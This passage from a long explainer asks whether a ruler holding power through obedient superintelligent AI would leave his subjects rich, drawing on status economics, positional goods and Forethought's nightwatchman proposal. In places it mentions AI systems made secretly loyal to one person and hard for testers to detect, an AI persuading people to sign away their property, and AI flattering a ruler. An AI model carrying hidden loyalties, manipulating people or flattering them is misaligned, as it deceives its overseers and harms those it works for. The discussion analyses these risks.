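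A ruler could want to punish people like this without caring about rank. But a ruler obsessed with rank might easily come to see disrespect as a crime. His critics would then be in danger even if he had no general wish to hurt anyone.

### Would a few victims be enough?

Even a ruler who enjoyed humiliating people might need only a few victims. At one an hour for ten hours a day, he would humiliate 3,650 people a year, fewer than one in two million of his subjects. That would be terrible for the victims, but everyone else could be rich. If he wanted only deference, he might not have to force anybody. If everyone were a millionaire, some people would probably be bored enough to volunteer to bow to him for a few years.

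A few thousand courtiers could probably satisfy a ruler who wants to see people grovel in front of him, and he could let everyone else become rich. They wouldn't satisfy one who enjoys knowing that billions of people are beneath him, but he could still let those billions be rich. His enjoyment would rule that out only if he wanted them to be miserable. Such a ruler is possible, but he would be much stranger than one who merely likes to win.

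Volunteers or robots acting as victims wouldn't satisfy a sadist. According to *What is malevolence?*, experiments suggest that sadistic people care whether the victim is really suffering. The psychologists Baumeister and Campbell suggested in 1999 that sadistic behaviour might be addictive, in which case a few victims might not satisfy the ruler for long. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

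The number of victims also depends on whom the ruler cares about. People can be very kind to those they count as their own and vicious to everyone else, often without noticing any contradiction. If a ruler's feelings work like this, we can't predict much about how he would treat any particular subject from the average of his goodwill and malice. He probably wouldn't count many of the people who had opposed his rise to power as his own, and there might be a billion of them.

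If there were several rulers, people's fate would depend on which one they lived under. If ten rulers each took a billion people and three of the ten liked to keep people down, three billion people would be kept down. Generous rulers could offer to take them in, but the reader who raised the urge to lord it over others in reply to *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* doubted that people would be free to leave, adding, "History has some lessons about that."

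Rivalry between rulers could also leave their subjects poor even if nobody wants them to be. Slepnev argues that rulers who compete with each other will resent spending anything on people who can't help them win. The winners will probably be those who care least about ordinary people. Herd expects this period of competition to be fairly short, because rulers can't keep piling up weapons forever without using them. He thinks even 1% of a rapidly growing economy would give people more than they have ever had. Slepnev thinks competition can use up any amount of resources, so people might never receive the 1%.

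His most unsettling objection is that a ruler who has plenty to spare, and wants to spend it on creatures he loves, might not love us. The ruler could create new beings who suited him better, or keep the people he liked and discard the rest, and nobody could stop him. He would probably prefer companions who were beautiful, funny and sincerely devoted to him over ten billion quarrelsome strangers.

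A ruler who wants new favourites could create a great many with 99.99% of the stars, so that desire alone doesn't explain why he would refuse everyone else the remaining 0.01%. The objection does show, though, that wanting admirers, friends or people to look after gives him no particular reason to look after existing humans. Being able to create new creatures could also help existing humans, if he preferred to be superior to his creations instead. But if those creatures could suffer, the harm would only move to them.

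### Whether secure power makes people kinder

These worries would fade if rulers outgrew the wish to dominate. Herd thinks most would, once nobody could threaten them, and he doubts anyone could hold a grudge for centuries.

Slepnev thinks rulers will refuse the honest adviser on whom much of this depends. He says rulers have always wanted yes-men, and he points to the American government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict what officials could do with it. A ruler whose AI flattered him could come to see himself as more and more important and other people as less and less real. Herd replies that a superintelligence would flatter the ruler only if he asked it to. But he admits in a footnote that leaders tend to collect flatterers and avoid people who raise painful questions, and that this could lead them to ask for flattery.

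The psychological evidence is mixed. Dorf on Law's *Avoiding the Perils of Power* (2016) discusses research by the psychologist Dacher Keltner, who found that the people who gain power are often considerate but tend to become more self-centred once they have it. This makes sense if people pay attention to others partly because they depend on them, as the powerless must but a ruler with obedient AI would not.

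In other experiments, people who felt powerful were more generous than those who didn't, as long as they knew their decisions would affect others in the future. An all-powerful ruler would certainly know that. But the volunteers had only a little power over some money during an experiment, and then went back to needing other people. We can't learn from either set of findings what happens to someone who fears nothing and needs no one, because psychologists have never been able to study such a person.

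Slepnev also argues that if people were good enough by nature, rich countries wouldn't have so much easily preventable homelessness. The 400 richest Americans had given away less than 6% of their combined wealth by 2023. That supports his low opinion of human generosity, but it doesn't show that subjects would be poor. If a ruler gave away 6% of the reachable stars, each of ten billion people would get about 12 billion stars. Ordinary selfishness would still leave subjects enormously rich, so the pessimistic case needs another reason they would be poor, such as fierce competition between rulers or a wish to keep people down.

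Even a ruler who would become kinder by reflecting on his life has to start reflecting. A commenter on the debate thinks Herd pictures the ruler as having some small chance each day of asking his AI to help him become a better person. If that chance were one in 10,000, he would be about 97% likely to ask within a century. But he might first ask for something that stopped him from ever asking for that help, such as a change to his mind that left him perfectly content with who he was. If the daily chance of that were three in 10,000, it would come first three times out of four.

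These numbers are invented, but they show why a very long life doesn't guarantee improvement. The commenter compares the ruler to a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and never faces a difficulty unless he asks for one. A wise AI could improve the odds by raising the subject itself, if the ruler had wanted an AI that would do so.

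## The case that subjects could be rich but not powerful

Even a ruler who never became kinder might let his subjects live in luxury, as long as none of them could overrule or overthrow him. Some oil states already have rich citizens with no vote. People who expect something similar after advanced AI think a ruler could easily share wealth but would lose power by sharing it.

### Why one person's power is another's loss

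In *Positional Goods and Asymmetric Development*, the economist Ugo Pagano uses Hirsch's term "positional goods" more narrowly than Hirsch, who applied it to unspoilt beaches as well as to status. Pagano points out that a person can enjoy a beach alone, and will probably enjoy it more that way. People with similar wealth and tastes could also share it equally. But a person can only exercise power over other people.

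Pagano uses Robinson Crusoe to explain the difference. While Robinson is alone, he can't tell private goods from public ones, and he can't have power. Once Friday arrives, the island has three kinds of good.

| | Robinson | Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Private good, such as a fish that Robinson eats | + | 0 |
| Public good, such as a beacon that attracts ships | + | + |
| Positional good, such as Robinson's command over Friday | + | − |

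If Robinson catches a fish and keeps it, Friday is no worse off than if Robinson had never caught it. But if Robinson gives orders, Friday has to take them. Pagano describes Robinson as consuming power and Friday as consuming a negative amount of it.

He measures the effect with a number, here called *t*, which is the amount of a good that one person consumes whenever another consumes one unit. For a private good *t* is 0, for a pure public good it is 1, and for a pure positional good it is −1. The same good can have different values of *t* for different people. An army makes all of a country's citizens safer, so for them *t* is 1, but for a rival country's citizens it may be −1.

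Suppose the ruler has 5 units of power and his only subject has −5. If they become equals, each ends up with 0, because neither can command the other. As Pagano puts it, "If everybody can be somebody, nobody can be somebody." Sharing their 100 ships equally, by contrast, would leave each with 50.

With more than one subject, it matters whom the ruler wants to command. A master puts the servant below zero and leaves everyone else at zero, whereas a football team at the top of the league puts every other team below it. A ruler who wants a few hundred servants could therefore leave nearly everyone at zero, while one who wants to command all of humanity would put ten billion people below zero.

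Pagano also works out how much of each good a society should produce. For a public good, we add up what one more unit is worth to everybody and compare that with the cost. For a good like universal command, we have to subtract what everybody else would pay to avoid it:

(value to the ruler) − (sum of the values to all the subjects) = cost of one more unit.

If each of ten billion subjects would pay a dollar to avoid one more unit of the ruler's power, he would have to value that unit at more than $10 billion for his gain to outweigh their loss. People tend to produce too much of a good that harms others because nobody makes them compensate those they harm. An all-powerful ruler would have even less reason to hold back, since obedient AI would give him the extra power for almost nothing.

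There are also goods, such as friendship, that people can enjoy only if others enjoy them too. Fiorito and Vatiero call these relational goods and contrast them with positional ones. A lonely ruler might raise a few people closer to his own level, because it's hard to be friends with someone who can't refuse you anything.

### Whether everyone can gain power at once

The political scientist James Read argues in *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?* (2011) that one person's power does not always come at another's expense, because people can also gain or lose power together. Thomas Hobbes, in one book, treated power as the amount by which one person's strength exceeds another's, so that equal powers cancel out. In *Leviathan*, he instead defined it as a person's "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good", which someone can have without anyone else losing.

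In Robert Dahl's well-known 1957 definition, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. This doesn't require B to end up worse off either. A good teacher uses such power every day for her pupils' benefit.

Elections are a better test, because the candidates really are rivals. Read draws on Mark Haugaard, who argues that the losers of a democratic election accept defeat because the rules give them a chance to win the next one. Both sides keep their ability to act, so they have more power in total than if the winner had crushed the loser. But the losers will accept defeat for this reason only if they can realistically hope to win later, and nobody could hope to win an election against a ruler with an invincible AI army.

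People can also create power by cooperating. The sociologist Talcott Parsons compared power to bank credit. Depositors trust a bank with their savings, the bank lends more, and the economy grows. Citizens can likewise trust a government with new powers and together achieve things none of them could achieve alone, as Americans did with the New Deal in the 1930s. But Read objects that Parsons explains only how the total grows, which is like knowing a country's GDP without knowing a typical household's income.

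Michael Mann, another sociologist, used Parsons's idea to describe how the first states arose in Mesopotamia, Egypt and elsewhere around 3000 BC. These states could do far more than the scattered communities before them, but Mann suspects that most people were worse off because they could no longer leave. An all-powerful ruler with superintelligent AI could likewise increase humanity's capabilities a trillionfold while leaving each subject with less say than a medieval peasant.

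Read makes three concessions that bring him close to Pagano on rulers who care only about rank. He accepts that some desires, such as the desire for glory that Hobbes describes, require somebody else's defeat, and that these are some people's strongest desires. He thinks people are very unlikely to gain power together when their power is highly unequal to begin with. And he says that benefits which come entirely from someone else's decision don't give the recipient much power, as when a slaveholder feeds his slaves well.

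But Read is right that there is more than one kind of power, and subjects could gain a great deal of power to do things without gaining any power over the ruler. A subject who could cure any illness she caught, live for a million years and travel to Mars would be able to do more than any king in history, yet the ruler's command over her would be no weaker. He would lose something only if she could refuse his orders, resist him or overrule him.

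Subjects could perhaps gain a little power too, depending on what the ruler wants. A prime minister is often the most powerful person in the country, even though voters can remove them. A ruler who wanted only to be more powerful than any other individual could therefore put up with elections. But a ruler who wanted to be sure that nobody could ever stop him could not allow even this much, because ten billion people with a little power each could combine it.

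Robert Gilpin, a theorist of international relations whom Read quotes, thought that states judge each other's wealth by how it changes their relative power, even when both are getting richer. A ruler who thought this way wouldn't mind his subjects owning swimming pools, but he would want to know whether they could also use their wealth to gain power.

### How wealth turns into power

Pagano thinks the relationship between wealth and power reversed when societies industrialised. In agrarian societies, people were born into a fixed rank, and their rank decided whether they could get rich or go to school. People could not accumulate wealth if it would upset the ranks. In industrial societies, people gain power and status by getting rich and educated. A ruler who wanted rich but powerless subjects would have to let wealth grow as it does in an industrial society while keeping power as fixed as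 it was in an agrarian one.

One reader of *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* doubts that wealth and power can be separated in this way. "Property is power," the reader writes, because rich people can pay for laws that make them richer, then use the extra money to do it again. The reader is worried about the rich taking from the poor. In a world with one all-powerful ruler, though, his subjects are the ones who might try to buy influence, and their money wouldn't get them far because his officials would be AI systems that don't need campaign donations or retirement savings.

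Subjects might have more success buying force. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) reports a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that this could fall below $1 once factories make enough of them. At $1 an hour, a subject with an income of $1 million a year could keep 114 robots working day and night. A million such subjects could pool their money and run 114 million. Most of those robots would cook and clean, but robots can also build weapons. Plotters may not need to match the whole army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from stepping in.

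Subjects could also try to turn the ruler's own machines against him. Forethought worries that someone building AI systems could make them secretly loyal to himself, and that these systems could pass the loyalty on to the systems they design. Testers might find this loyalty very hard to detect. Forethought has in mind a company boss or a politician seizing power this way, but a ruler who had done so would realise that somebody else might do the same to him. He would therefore have good reason to closely watch advanced chips and the people who understand them.

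Owning stars would worry him even more. A star like the Sun gives off about 19 trillion times as much energy as all of humanity uses today. A subject with a single star might be able to threaten the ruler if attackers have the advantage in space, or ignore him for ever if defenders do. Either way, a ruler who cared about power would have a reason to withhold the star. He might have won power himself by taking the resources of the solar system before anyone else could, as Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns a country or company might. If so, he would know that resources can bring power.

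A ruler who cares only about rank could let his subjects consume but not own. He could give them houses, medicine, holidays and all the energy they need at home, while keeping the stars, chip factories and spacecraft for himself. This needn't make their lives much worse, because a person who receives a steady supply of starlight can live as long as the star's owner, provided the supply continues.

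Some goods, however, such as education, computing power and enhanced intelligence, make life better but also make people harder to control. Just as Pagano's agrarian elites kept education to themselves, a ruler might withhold mental enhancement to preserve his rank. But if his own AI were vastly more intelligent than any enhanced human, he might let his subjects become geniuses, since he would have little to fear from them as long as they had no factories.

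Or the ruler could change what people want. The political theorist Steven Lukes argues that the most effective kind of power prevents conflict from starting by shaping people's desires. A ruler with superintelligent AI and control over everyone's information could probably do this better than any propaganda ministry. If he could make sure nobody would ever want to use a star against him, he could safely give everyone a star. They would be very rich, and perhaps very happy, but in exchange they would have lost control of their own minds.

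### Whether comfort would last without power

Many people expect that comfort without power would erode so gradually that nobody could point to the moment it went wrong. In their scenario, the ruler pays everyone a generous allowance for the first decade. Then some grand project needs more energy, and the allowance shrinks a little. People complain, and the ruler, who has supported them for years, thinks they are ungrateful. Before long he is hearing clever arguments that they never deserved the allowance.

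People do find such arguments when they need them. Europeans had largely stopped enslaving one another by the time they began to colonise the Americas, but once plantations made slavery profitable, they found religious reasons to enslave Africans.

But the colonists wanted the labour. A ruler with obedient AI would have nothing comparable to gain. If his subjects live on 0.01% of the reachable stars, taking everything from them would increase his holdings by a ten-thousandth. Kings who robbed their subjects usually had wars to pay for or rivals to weaken, and a secure ruler has neither. The growing inequality that the reader of *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* predicts also depends on people who still want more and can get it by taking from others.

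This is a good answer to the fear that the ruler would turn greedy, but a weaker answer to the fear that he would lose interest or lose his temper. A ruler with no reason to take people's income away may also have no reason to keep paying it. Subjects who could live for an extremely long time would also have to worry about very small risks.

Suppose that each year there is a one in a million chance that the ruler cuts everyone off, and that being cut off kills them. They would then live in comfort for a million years on average. Most people today would call that safe, but a subject with 20 million stars could have lived so much longer that she would lose nearly all of her years. If each tenfold increase in lifespan is worth the same, a ruler who never meant any harm would have deprived her of about 90% of what she could have gained from a longer life.

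The risk that a ruler stops paying might fall over time. After a thousand years he might pay out of habit, or he might have told his AI systems to continue the payments after his death. But for subjects to get anything like the full benefit, the risk has to fall almost to zero and stay there, which would require the ruler to make them a promise he couldn't break.

### A promise the ruler could not break

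A ruler could order his AI systems to refuse any later order to take away his subjects' share. This would work only if the systems would disobey him, so he would have to give up some of his power.

A ruler who cares only about owning the most loses almost nothing by promising others a ten-thousandth of the stars for good, because he is still far ahead. But a ruler who most wants power over people loses a great deal of it, because ten billion people live on that ten-thousandth. As long as he can take their stars back, they all have to be careful not to offend him. Once he can't, they can mock him openly.

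A ruler who enjoys being able to do as he likes would probably hand out only wealth he could take back. His subjects might have the same houses and long lives as people with a guaranteed share, until he changed his mind. This makes it hard to judge from a ruler's generosity whether his subjects are safe.

Rulers have sometimes accepted limits on their power because they needed loans, and nobody wanted to lend to a king who could refuse to repay. A ruler who owns nearly everything doesn't need to borrow. He might still limit his own power out of kindness, or because he didn't trust the person he would be in 500 years.

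A group of rulers would have a more selfish motive for protecting property. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that people avoid seizing property even when it would be easy, because each of them fears being the next victim if seizure becomes normal. Assadi is explaining why AI systems that owned property might respect ours, but ten human rulers could reason the same way. Each might agree to protect property so that the other nine could not rob him. A single secure ruler has no such fear, so he would not have this reason to protect anyone's property.

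Even the ten rulers might protect only each other. *On Owning Galaxies* raises this possibility about AI systems, which might respect one another's property but not that of humans, just as people ignore dogs' claims to the trees they mark.

The ruler could also guarantee only part of what he gives. A reader of Forethought's nightwatchman proposal suggests increasing everyone's resources tenfold at a time and checking what happens before the next increase. About 13 such steps would take people from the energy they use today to an equal share of the Sun's whole output. A ruler could promise never to reverse a step but keep the right to decide on the next one, so his subjects would be sure of what they had and he could still reward people who pleased him. His hold on them would weaken with every step, though, because people who already have plenty have less reason to please him to get more.

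### Would anybody still own a galaxy?

All this assumes that property rights will still be respected. *On Owning Galaxies* points out that these rights are entries in government databases and have always depended on somebody's willingness to use force. The Spanish had better weapons than the Aztecs, so they took the Aztecs' gold. A chief executive who had made a superintelligence loyal to himself would be very unlikely to resign just because the board had the legal right to dismiss him. An advanced AI might not even have to break the law to take people's property, since it could persuade them to sign it away.

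*Dos Capital* argues that it is just as odd to assume property rights will last forever "on the level of owning galaxies" when we can't count on them to last even on Earth under normal conditions.

Scott Alexander defends the assumption as one possibility among several. In the discussion of *On Owning Galaxies*, he argues that AI companies may keep training their systems to serve users, obey national law and defer to some kind of board. An executive who wanted the systems to follow his own wishes instead would have to get past his safety staff, the shareholders and the government. Alexander compares him to the head of a hospital who wants the staff to poison the 1% of patients he dislikes. Others in the discussion are less reassured. One points out that Stalin took control largely by putting loyal people in the right jobs, and another asks what would happen if a whole company decided to cheat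 everyone else.

Alexander replies that plotters would need help from part of the existing elite, who would probably keep their money for the same reasons they keep it now. This might protect the people who helped, but it would do much less for everyone else. Most of Alexander's case concerns how hard it would be for an all-powerful ruler to emerge. If one emerged anyway, his subjects, like the Aztecs, would own only what he chose not to take.

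### A nightwatchman at every star

Forethought proposes a way to protect property by force without arming its owners. Every probe that leaves the solar system to settle another star would have to carry a superintelligent AI called a nightwatchman. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that does little more than protect people and enforce contracts. The nightwatchman would always be stronger than anyone else at that star. It would enforce a short code that required people to respect property and banned them from destroying the universe or causing suffering on an astronomical scale. Otherwise the inhabitants could live as they pleased.

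Forethought wants a nightwatchman at every star because help from elsewhere would come too late. If someone conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and might not want to fight over it even then. By comparison, past empires held together with message delays of up to about three months. The nightwatchman would therefore have to prevent crimes instead of punishing them. It would watch heavy industry and the building of new AI systems, and it would stop any probe from leaving without a nightwatchman of its own.

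If a nightwatchman stopped every owner from attacking anyone else, a subject could own 20 million stars without endangering the ruler. That would remove one of the ruler's main reasons for withholding productive resources. The subject would be enormously rich and could run her own affairs, but she would have no power over anybody outside her territory. A ruler who wanted only to be safe and to own the most could accept that.

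Forethought's reasons for denying everyone the power to attack apply to good people as well as bad ones. It may be physically possible to trigger vacuum decay, a chain reaction that would destroy everything in a bubble expanding at the speed of light. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that people could ever do this on purpose. Nobody should have that power, including the ruler. If the code bound him too, obeying it would not weaken his subjects relative to him, but if he exempted himself, the nightwatchmen would only protect his position.

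A lot depends on who could change the code. Forethought suggests that legitimate authorities should be able to update it, for example after a vote of everyone. A ruler who was the only authority could rewrite the code so that the nightwatchmen confiscated the stars they had been protecting for subjects. Forethought says it would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code. It thinks people will probably be able to build AI systems with such guarantees one day, but it wouldn't trust any government with this much surveillance now.

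The proposal would be risky even with good intentions. A flaw shared by all the nightwatchmen would affect every settlement at once. Building them differently to avoid this would create more chances for one to be faulty. A bad code might also last forever. The code would leave much of ordinary politics undecided too. Some readers of *AI 2040* thought a ban on slavery and torture could come with a right to leave, but one of them expected a ban on brainwashing to be harder to define. A subject who could neither leave nor think for herself would be subordinate even if nobody touched her property.

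Distance might protect some subjects better than any law. An order from Earth would take about 2.5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy. Because the universe is expanding, messages from Earth would eventually stop reaching the most distant settlements, as Forethought points out. The ruler couldn't change the rules there after that, so a subject who had left with an honest nightwatchman would be safe from the ruler's changes of mind. To keep that power, a ruler would have to keep his subjects close to home or send them out with nightwatchmen that would always do what he would have wanted.

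## What exactly the ruler compares: rank, share, ratio or gap

A ruler who only wants to own more than anyone else can let his subjects have almost everything, while one who wants to be as many times richer than them as possible wants them to have almost nothing. Both could truthfully say that they only wanted to stay on top, so optimists and pessimists about rank may both be right because they have different rulers in mind.

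### One ruler and ten billion equal subjects

A simple model makes the difference exact. It was made up for this question, not taken from the economists discussed below, and it covers wealth but not power.

Suppose a ruler owns a fraction *s* of the world's total resources *R*, and *N* = 10¹⁰ subjects share the rest equally. The ruler then holds *sR* and each subject holds (1 − *s*)*R*/*N*.

| Measure | The ruler's position |
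|---|---|
| Ordinal rank | first if *s* > 1/(*N* + 1) |
| Share | *s* |
| Ratio | *sN*/(1 − *s*) |
| Gap | *R*[*s* − (1 − *s*)/*N*] |

The ruler ranks first if he has more than any one subject, which means *sR* > (1 − *s*)*R*/*N*, or *s* > 1/(*N* + 1). An equal division among him and his subjects would give him exactly 1/(*N* + 1), so he needs only slightly more than about one ten-billionth of the total. The other measures have no such threshold and only vary with the size of his lead.

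| Ruler's share | Ratio to each subject | Gap, as part of the total | Each subject's part of an equal division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 million | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 10 billion | 50% | 50% |
| 99% | 990 billion | 99% | 1% |
| 99.99% | 100 trillion | 99.99% | 0.01% |

The ruler is first in every row. To be a million times richer than each subject, he needs only about 0.01% of the total, because ten billion people divide the rest. The richest people today are already about that far ahead of the average person. If the stingy ruler in the earlier star arithmetic kept 0.01% and gave his subjects the other 99.99%, he would still be a million times richer than anyone else.

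### Keeping a lead while the total grows

As with the 90 ships and the 10, a ruler who keeps the same fraction of a growing total keeps his rank, share and ratio, because *R* doesn't appear in those formulas. His gap widens. None of the four measures gets worse for him, so he has no reason to object unless he wants to improve his position.

Some rulers could keep their position with much less than a fixed share. Suppose a ruler starts with 99.99% of everything, and the total then grows tenfold.

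| What he wants to keep | Smallest share he needs afterwards | How many times richer each subject can become |
|---|---|---|
| First place | just over one ten-billionth | 100,000 |
| The same gap | about 10% | 90,000 |
| The same share | 99.99% | 10 |
| The same ratio | 99.99% | 10 |

A ruler with 10 billion subjects might own 9,999 of the world's 10,000 ships and let them share the other one. If the fleet grows to 100,000, he can keep his 9,999 and let them share the other 90,001. The gap between him and each subject is still almost exactly 9,999 ships, but he has gone from being 100 trillion times richer than each of them to about a billion times richer. If he cares about ratios, he will consider himself worse off.

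The starting point matters as well. A ruler who begins with half of everything and only wants to keep that share will leave his subjects the other half, however large the total becomes. A ruler who is no greedier but begins with 99.99% will leave them 0.01%.

### Taking more when the total stays the same

Growth can't continue forever, because a civilization can reach only so many galaxies. Once *R* stops growing, the ruler can improve his position only at his subjects' expense. As *s* approaches 1, his share approaches 1, his gap approaches *R*, and his ratio grows without limit, while his rank stays the same. Two rulers who measure their lead the same way may therefore treat their subjects in opposite ways if one wants to keep his lead and the other wants to make it as large as possible.

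How much a ruler gains by taking more depends on which measure he cares about. Suppose his ten billion subjects together hold 1% of everything and he cuts that to 0.01%, taking 99% of what they own. His share and his gap over the average subject each grow by only about 1%, but the ratio of his wealth to the average subject's grows about a hundredfold, from 990 billion to 100 trillion. If he cuts their part by another factor of 100, his gap grows by about 0.01%, while the ratio grows a hundredfold again.

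A ruler who cares about share or gap soon has very little left to gain by taking more from his subjects. But a ruler who cares about ratio keeps gaining, because his ratio rises without limit as their wealth shrinks towards zero. He might stop only when they had just enough to stay alive, since he needs living people to compare himself with. He would also be pleased if their numbers grew. Twice as many subjects living on the same total would each own half as much, which would double his ratio without his taking any stars.

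A ruler who cared only about having the largest possible share would still take everything for a gain of 1%, so the pessimists are right about pure maximisers of share, ratio or gap. Most people have other feelings too, and a weak feeling can change the result much more easily under some measures than others.

### How far a little goodwill goes

Suppose the ruler also cares slightly about his subjects, so we add a term *a* ln(1 − *s*) to whatever he enjoys, where 1 − *s* is the subjects' share of the total and *a* is the strength of his goodwill. Because of the logarithm, doubling their wealth pleases him equally whether they are poor or rich.

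A ruler who values his share then wants to make

*s* + *a* ln(1 − *s*)

as large as possible. Taking a little more raises the first part at a rate of 1 and lowers the second at a rate of *a*/(1 − *s*). The two balance when 1 − *s* = *a*, so he gives away exactly the fraction *a*. A ruler who values the gap as a proportion of the total gives away almost exactly the same amount.

If the ruler's goodwill, *a*, is 0.01, the most he would give up to double all his subjects' wealth is about 0.7% of the total. Even this little goodwill leaves them with 1% of everything, or two billion stars each if people can reach all the stars in the earlier estimate. The ruler who kept 99.99% would have an *a* of only 0.0001.

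If the ruler instead values the logarithm of his ratio, he wants to maximise

ln[*sN*/(1 − *s*)] + *a* ln(1 − *s*) = ln *s* + (*a* − 1) ln(1 − *s*) + ln *N*.

If *a* is 1 or less, this keeps growing as *s* approaches 1, so he gives nothing. If *a* is greater than 1, he gives away 1 − 1/*a* of the total, which is half when *a* is 2 and about 1% when *a* is 1.01. The cut-off is at 1 because, when he already owns nearly everything, halving his subjects' wealth almost exactly doubles his ratio. He gains about ln 2 from the better ratio and loses *a* ln 2 in goodwill. If *a* is 1 or less, the halving is worth it to him, and so is each further halving, however poor they have become.

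We shouldn't read too much into two different rulers having the same value of *a*, because a share can't exceed 1 while the logarithm of a ratio has no upper limit. But changing the scale doesn't remove the difference between the rulers. A ruler who gives weight *b* to his share always gives away a positive amount, *a*/*b*, while one who gives weight *b* to the logarithm of his ratio gives nothing unless *a* is greater than *b*.

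So it matters how much of his pleasure comes from ratios. Suppose he cares mostly about being first, a little about his subjects (*a* = 0.01) and even less about the logarithm of his ratio (*b* = 0.001). He then keeps *b*/*a*, or a tenth of everything, and gives away the rest. If the two weights were swapped, his subjects would get nothing.

A ruler who valued the plain ratio, without the logarithm, would be worse. As his subjects' wealth approaches zero, the ratio grows so much faster than his sympathy that no value of *a*, however large, would stop him from impoverishing them. But it is hard to believe that anyone would feel a hundred times happier being 100 trillion times richer than others instead of a trillion times richer.

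Suppose instead that his pleasure levels off. If it equals ratio/(ratio + 1,000,000), it always stays below 1 and reaches half when he is a million times richer than each subject. With a goodwill of 0.01, he would keep only about 9.5% of everything, but he would still be about a billion times richer than each subject and have 99.9% of the pleasure that rank could give him. Even with a goodwill of only 0.0001, he would give away about 38%.

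A ruler who cares about the gap can also keep all growth for himself, if he counts the gap in stars and each extra star pleases him as much as the one before. He will hand out stars until he would rather keep the next one. With the same logarithmic goodwill, this happens when his subjects have a fixed number of stars between them, so if the total then grows tenfold, they get no richer. A ruler who only wants to keep his gap does the opposite. For subjects to share in growth, the ruler has to care less about each extra star as he gets more of them, or measure the gap as a proportion.

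The ruler who cares only about ordinal rank is the hardest to predict. Every division that leaves him first is equally good to him, so even a slight feeling toward his subjects decides which one he chooses. He keeps barely more than an equal portion if he feels slight goodwill, but leaves them as little as he can if he feels slight malice, which would make *a* negative.

The split could also depend on how much the ruler wants wealth for his own comfort. Once he is sure of first place, he weighs his own wealth against other people's, as an ordinary person with a vast fortune would. If he values both logarithmically, and his own a hundred times as much as theirs, he gives them 1/101 of everything.

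He would probably want some margin, though. If he kept only slightly more than an equal share, any subject who saved a little more than the others would overtake him.

### What economists mean by status

Economists distinguish between ordinal status, which depends only on a person's rank, and cardinal status, which also depends on how far apart people are. *Wage inequality, labor income taxes, and the notion of social status* (Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2019) defines both in terms of income. If status is ordinal, two people in the same place in their societies' income distributions have the same status, whatever they earn. If it is cardinal, a person can lose status when people below them get richer, even if nobody overtakes them. Economists' cardinal measures include the difference between a person's consumption and the average, and the ratio of the two, so share, ratio and gap are all cardinal.

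Switching between ordinal and cardinal status can overturn a theory's conclusions. In *Ordinal vs cardinal status*, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2008) took two well-known results, one that assumed ordinal status and one that assumed cardinal status, and found that neither held when they switched the assumption.

In most ordinal theories, people compete for rank. In *Running to Keep in the Same Place* (Hopkins and Kornienko 2004), people care about their rank in the consumption of one visible good, and each spends more on it than is good for them because everyone else does too. In a richer society, almost everyone spends more on the visible good, and a person is worse off than someone with the same income in a poorer society. This doesn't mean that growth makes people worse off on the whole, since most people in the richer society have higher incomes.

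Hopkins and Kornienko found in *Status, Affluence, and Inequality* that raising the incomes of the poorest makes them better off but also intensifies competition for status. As a result, people in the middle can end up worse off even if their own incomes have risen. A ruler's subjects might therefore waste part of what he gave them on outdoing one another.

The ruler would hardly need to join this race. In Bilancini and Boncinelli's 2019 model, people can't see each other's incomes, so the rich prove theirs by buying a visible but useless good. They spend just enough that copying them isn't worthwhile for the poor. Without a tax, this amount is always less than a poor person could earn by working all the time. If the same logic applied to a ruler with a million times each subject's income, he could prove his rank by spending less than about a millionth of his income. He might not even have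 to spend that, because Bilancini and Boncinelli point out that nobody would gain by showing off if incomes were public, and a ruler with obedient AI could publish a list of them.

The same reasoning helps explain why people who are only slightly ahead can find sharing wealth unwelcome. In *Redistribution and the notion of social status*, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2012) found that taking from the rich and giving to the poor increases waste if status is ordinal. With more money, poorer people can afford better imitations, so the rich have to spend more to stand out. If status is cardinal, however, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2008) showed in *Redistribution and the Notion of Social Status* that the same redistribution can leave some people better off and nobody worse off. This may be because being rich gives people less of an advantage in status when the poor are less far behind, so they may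 compete less to be rich.

A ruler is in an unusual position in these theories because nobody is above him. Hopkins (2021), in *Cardinal Sins*, defines a person's status as

−*αD* − *βA*,

where *D* is the average distance to people who consume more than this person, *A* is the average distance to people who consume less, and everyone counts in both averages. The number *α* is how much a person minds being behind, and *β* is their attitude to being ahead. For a ruler at the very top, *D* is zero, and *A* is practically the same as the gap between him and one subject. Everything then depends on *β*.

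If *β* is negative, the ruler enjoys the gap between himself and the people below him, which Hopkins calls rivalrous preferences. If it is positive, the gap makes him feel guilty, and economists call him inequity averse. If it is zero, he compares himself only with people above him and stops caring about status once he reaches the top. Hopkins cites a study in which consumers compared themselves only upwards. Once he was at the top, a ruler like that would do no harm out of concern for rank, unless he found somebody new to look up to.

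The strength of a ruler's reaction to his subjects' wealth also depends on whether each extra bit of lead is worth more or less to him than the one before. Clark and Oswald (1998), in *Comparison-concave utility and following behaviour in social and economic settings*, describe a person who cares partly about what they have and partly about how it compares with what others have. If the person has *x* and others have *m* on average, the person's wellbeing is

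*w* × *v*(*x* − *m*) + (1 − *w*) × *u*(*x*) − *c*(*x*).

Here *v* is the pleasure of being ahead, *u* is the ordinary usefulness of *x*, and *c* is the cost of getting it. The weight *w* runs from 0, for someone who never compares themselves with the neighbours, to 1, for someone who cares only about that comparison. Clark and Oswald also consider using the ratio *x*/*m* instead of the gap.

If the neighbours all buy bigger cars, the person is worse off in every case, but their response depends on the shape of *v*. If each extra bit of lead matters less the further ahead they are, losing some of their lead makes the next bit matter more, so they buy a bigger car too. If each extra bit matters more the further ahead they are, losing some lead makes the next bit matter less, so they buy a smaller car and spend the money on something else. If every bit matters equally, the neighbours' cars don't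 affect their choice. In the ratio version, the person copies the neighbours only if the value of an extra bit of lead falls fast enough as the lead grows. The logarithm is exactly on the borderline, so someone who values the logarithm of the ratio buys the same car whatever the neighbours do.

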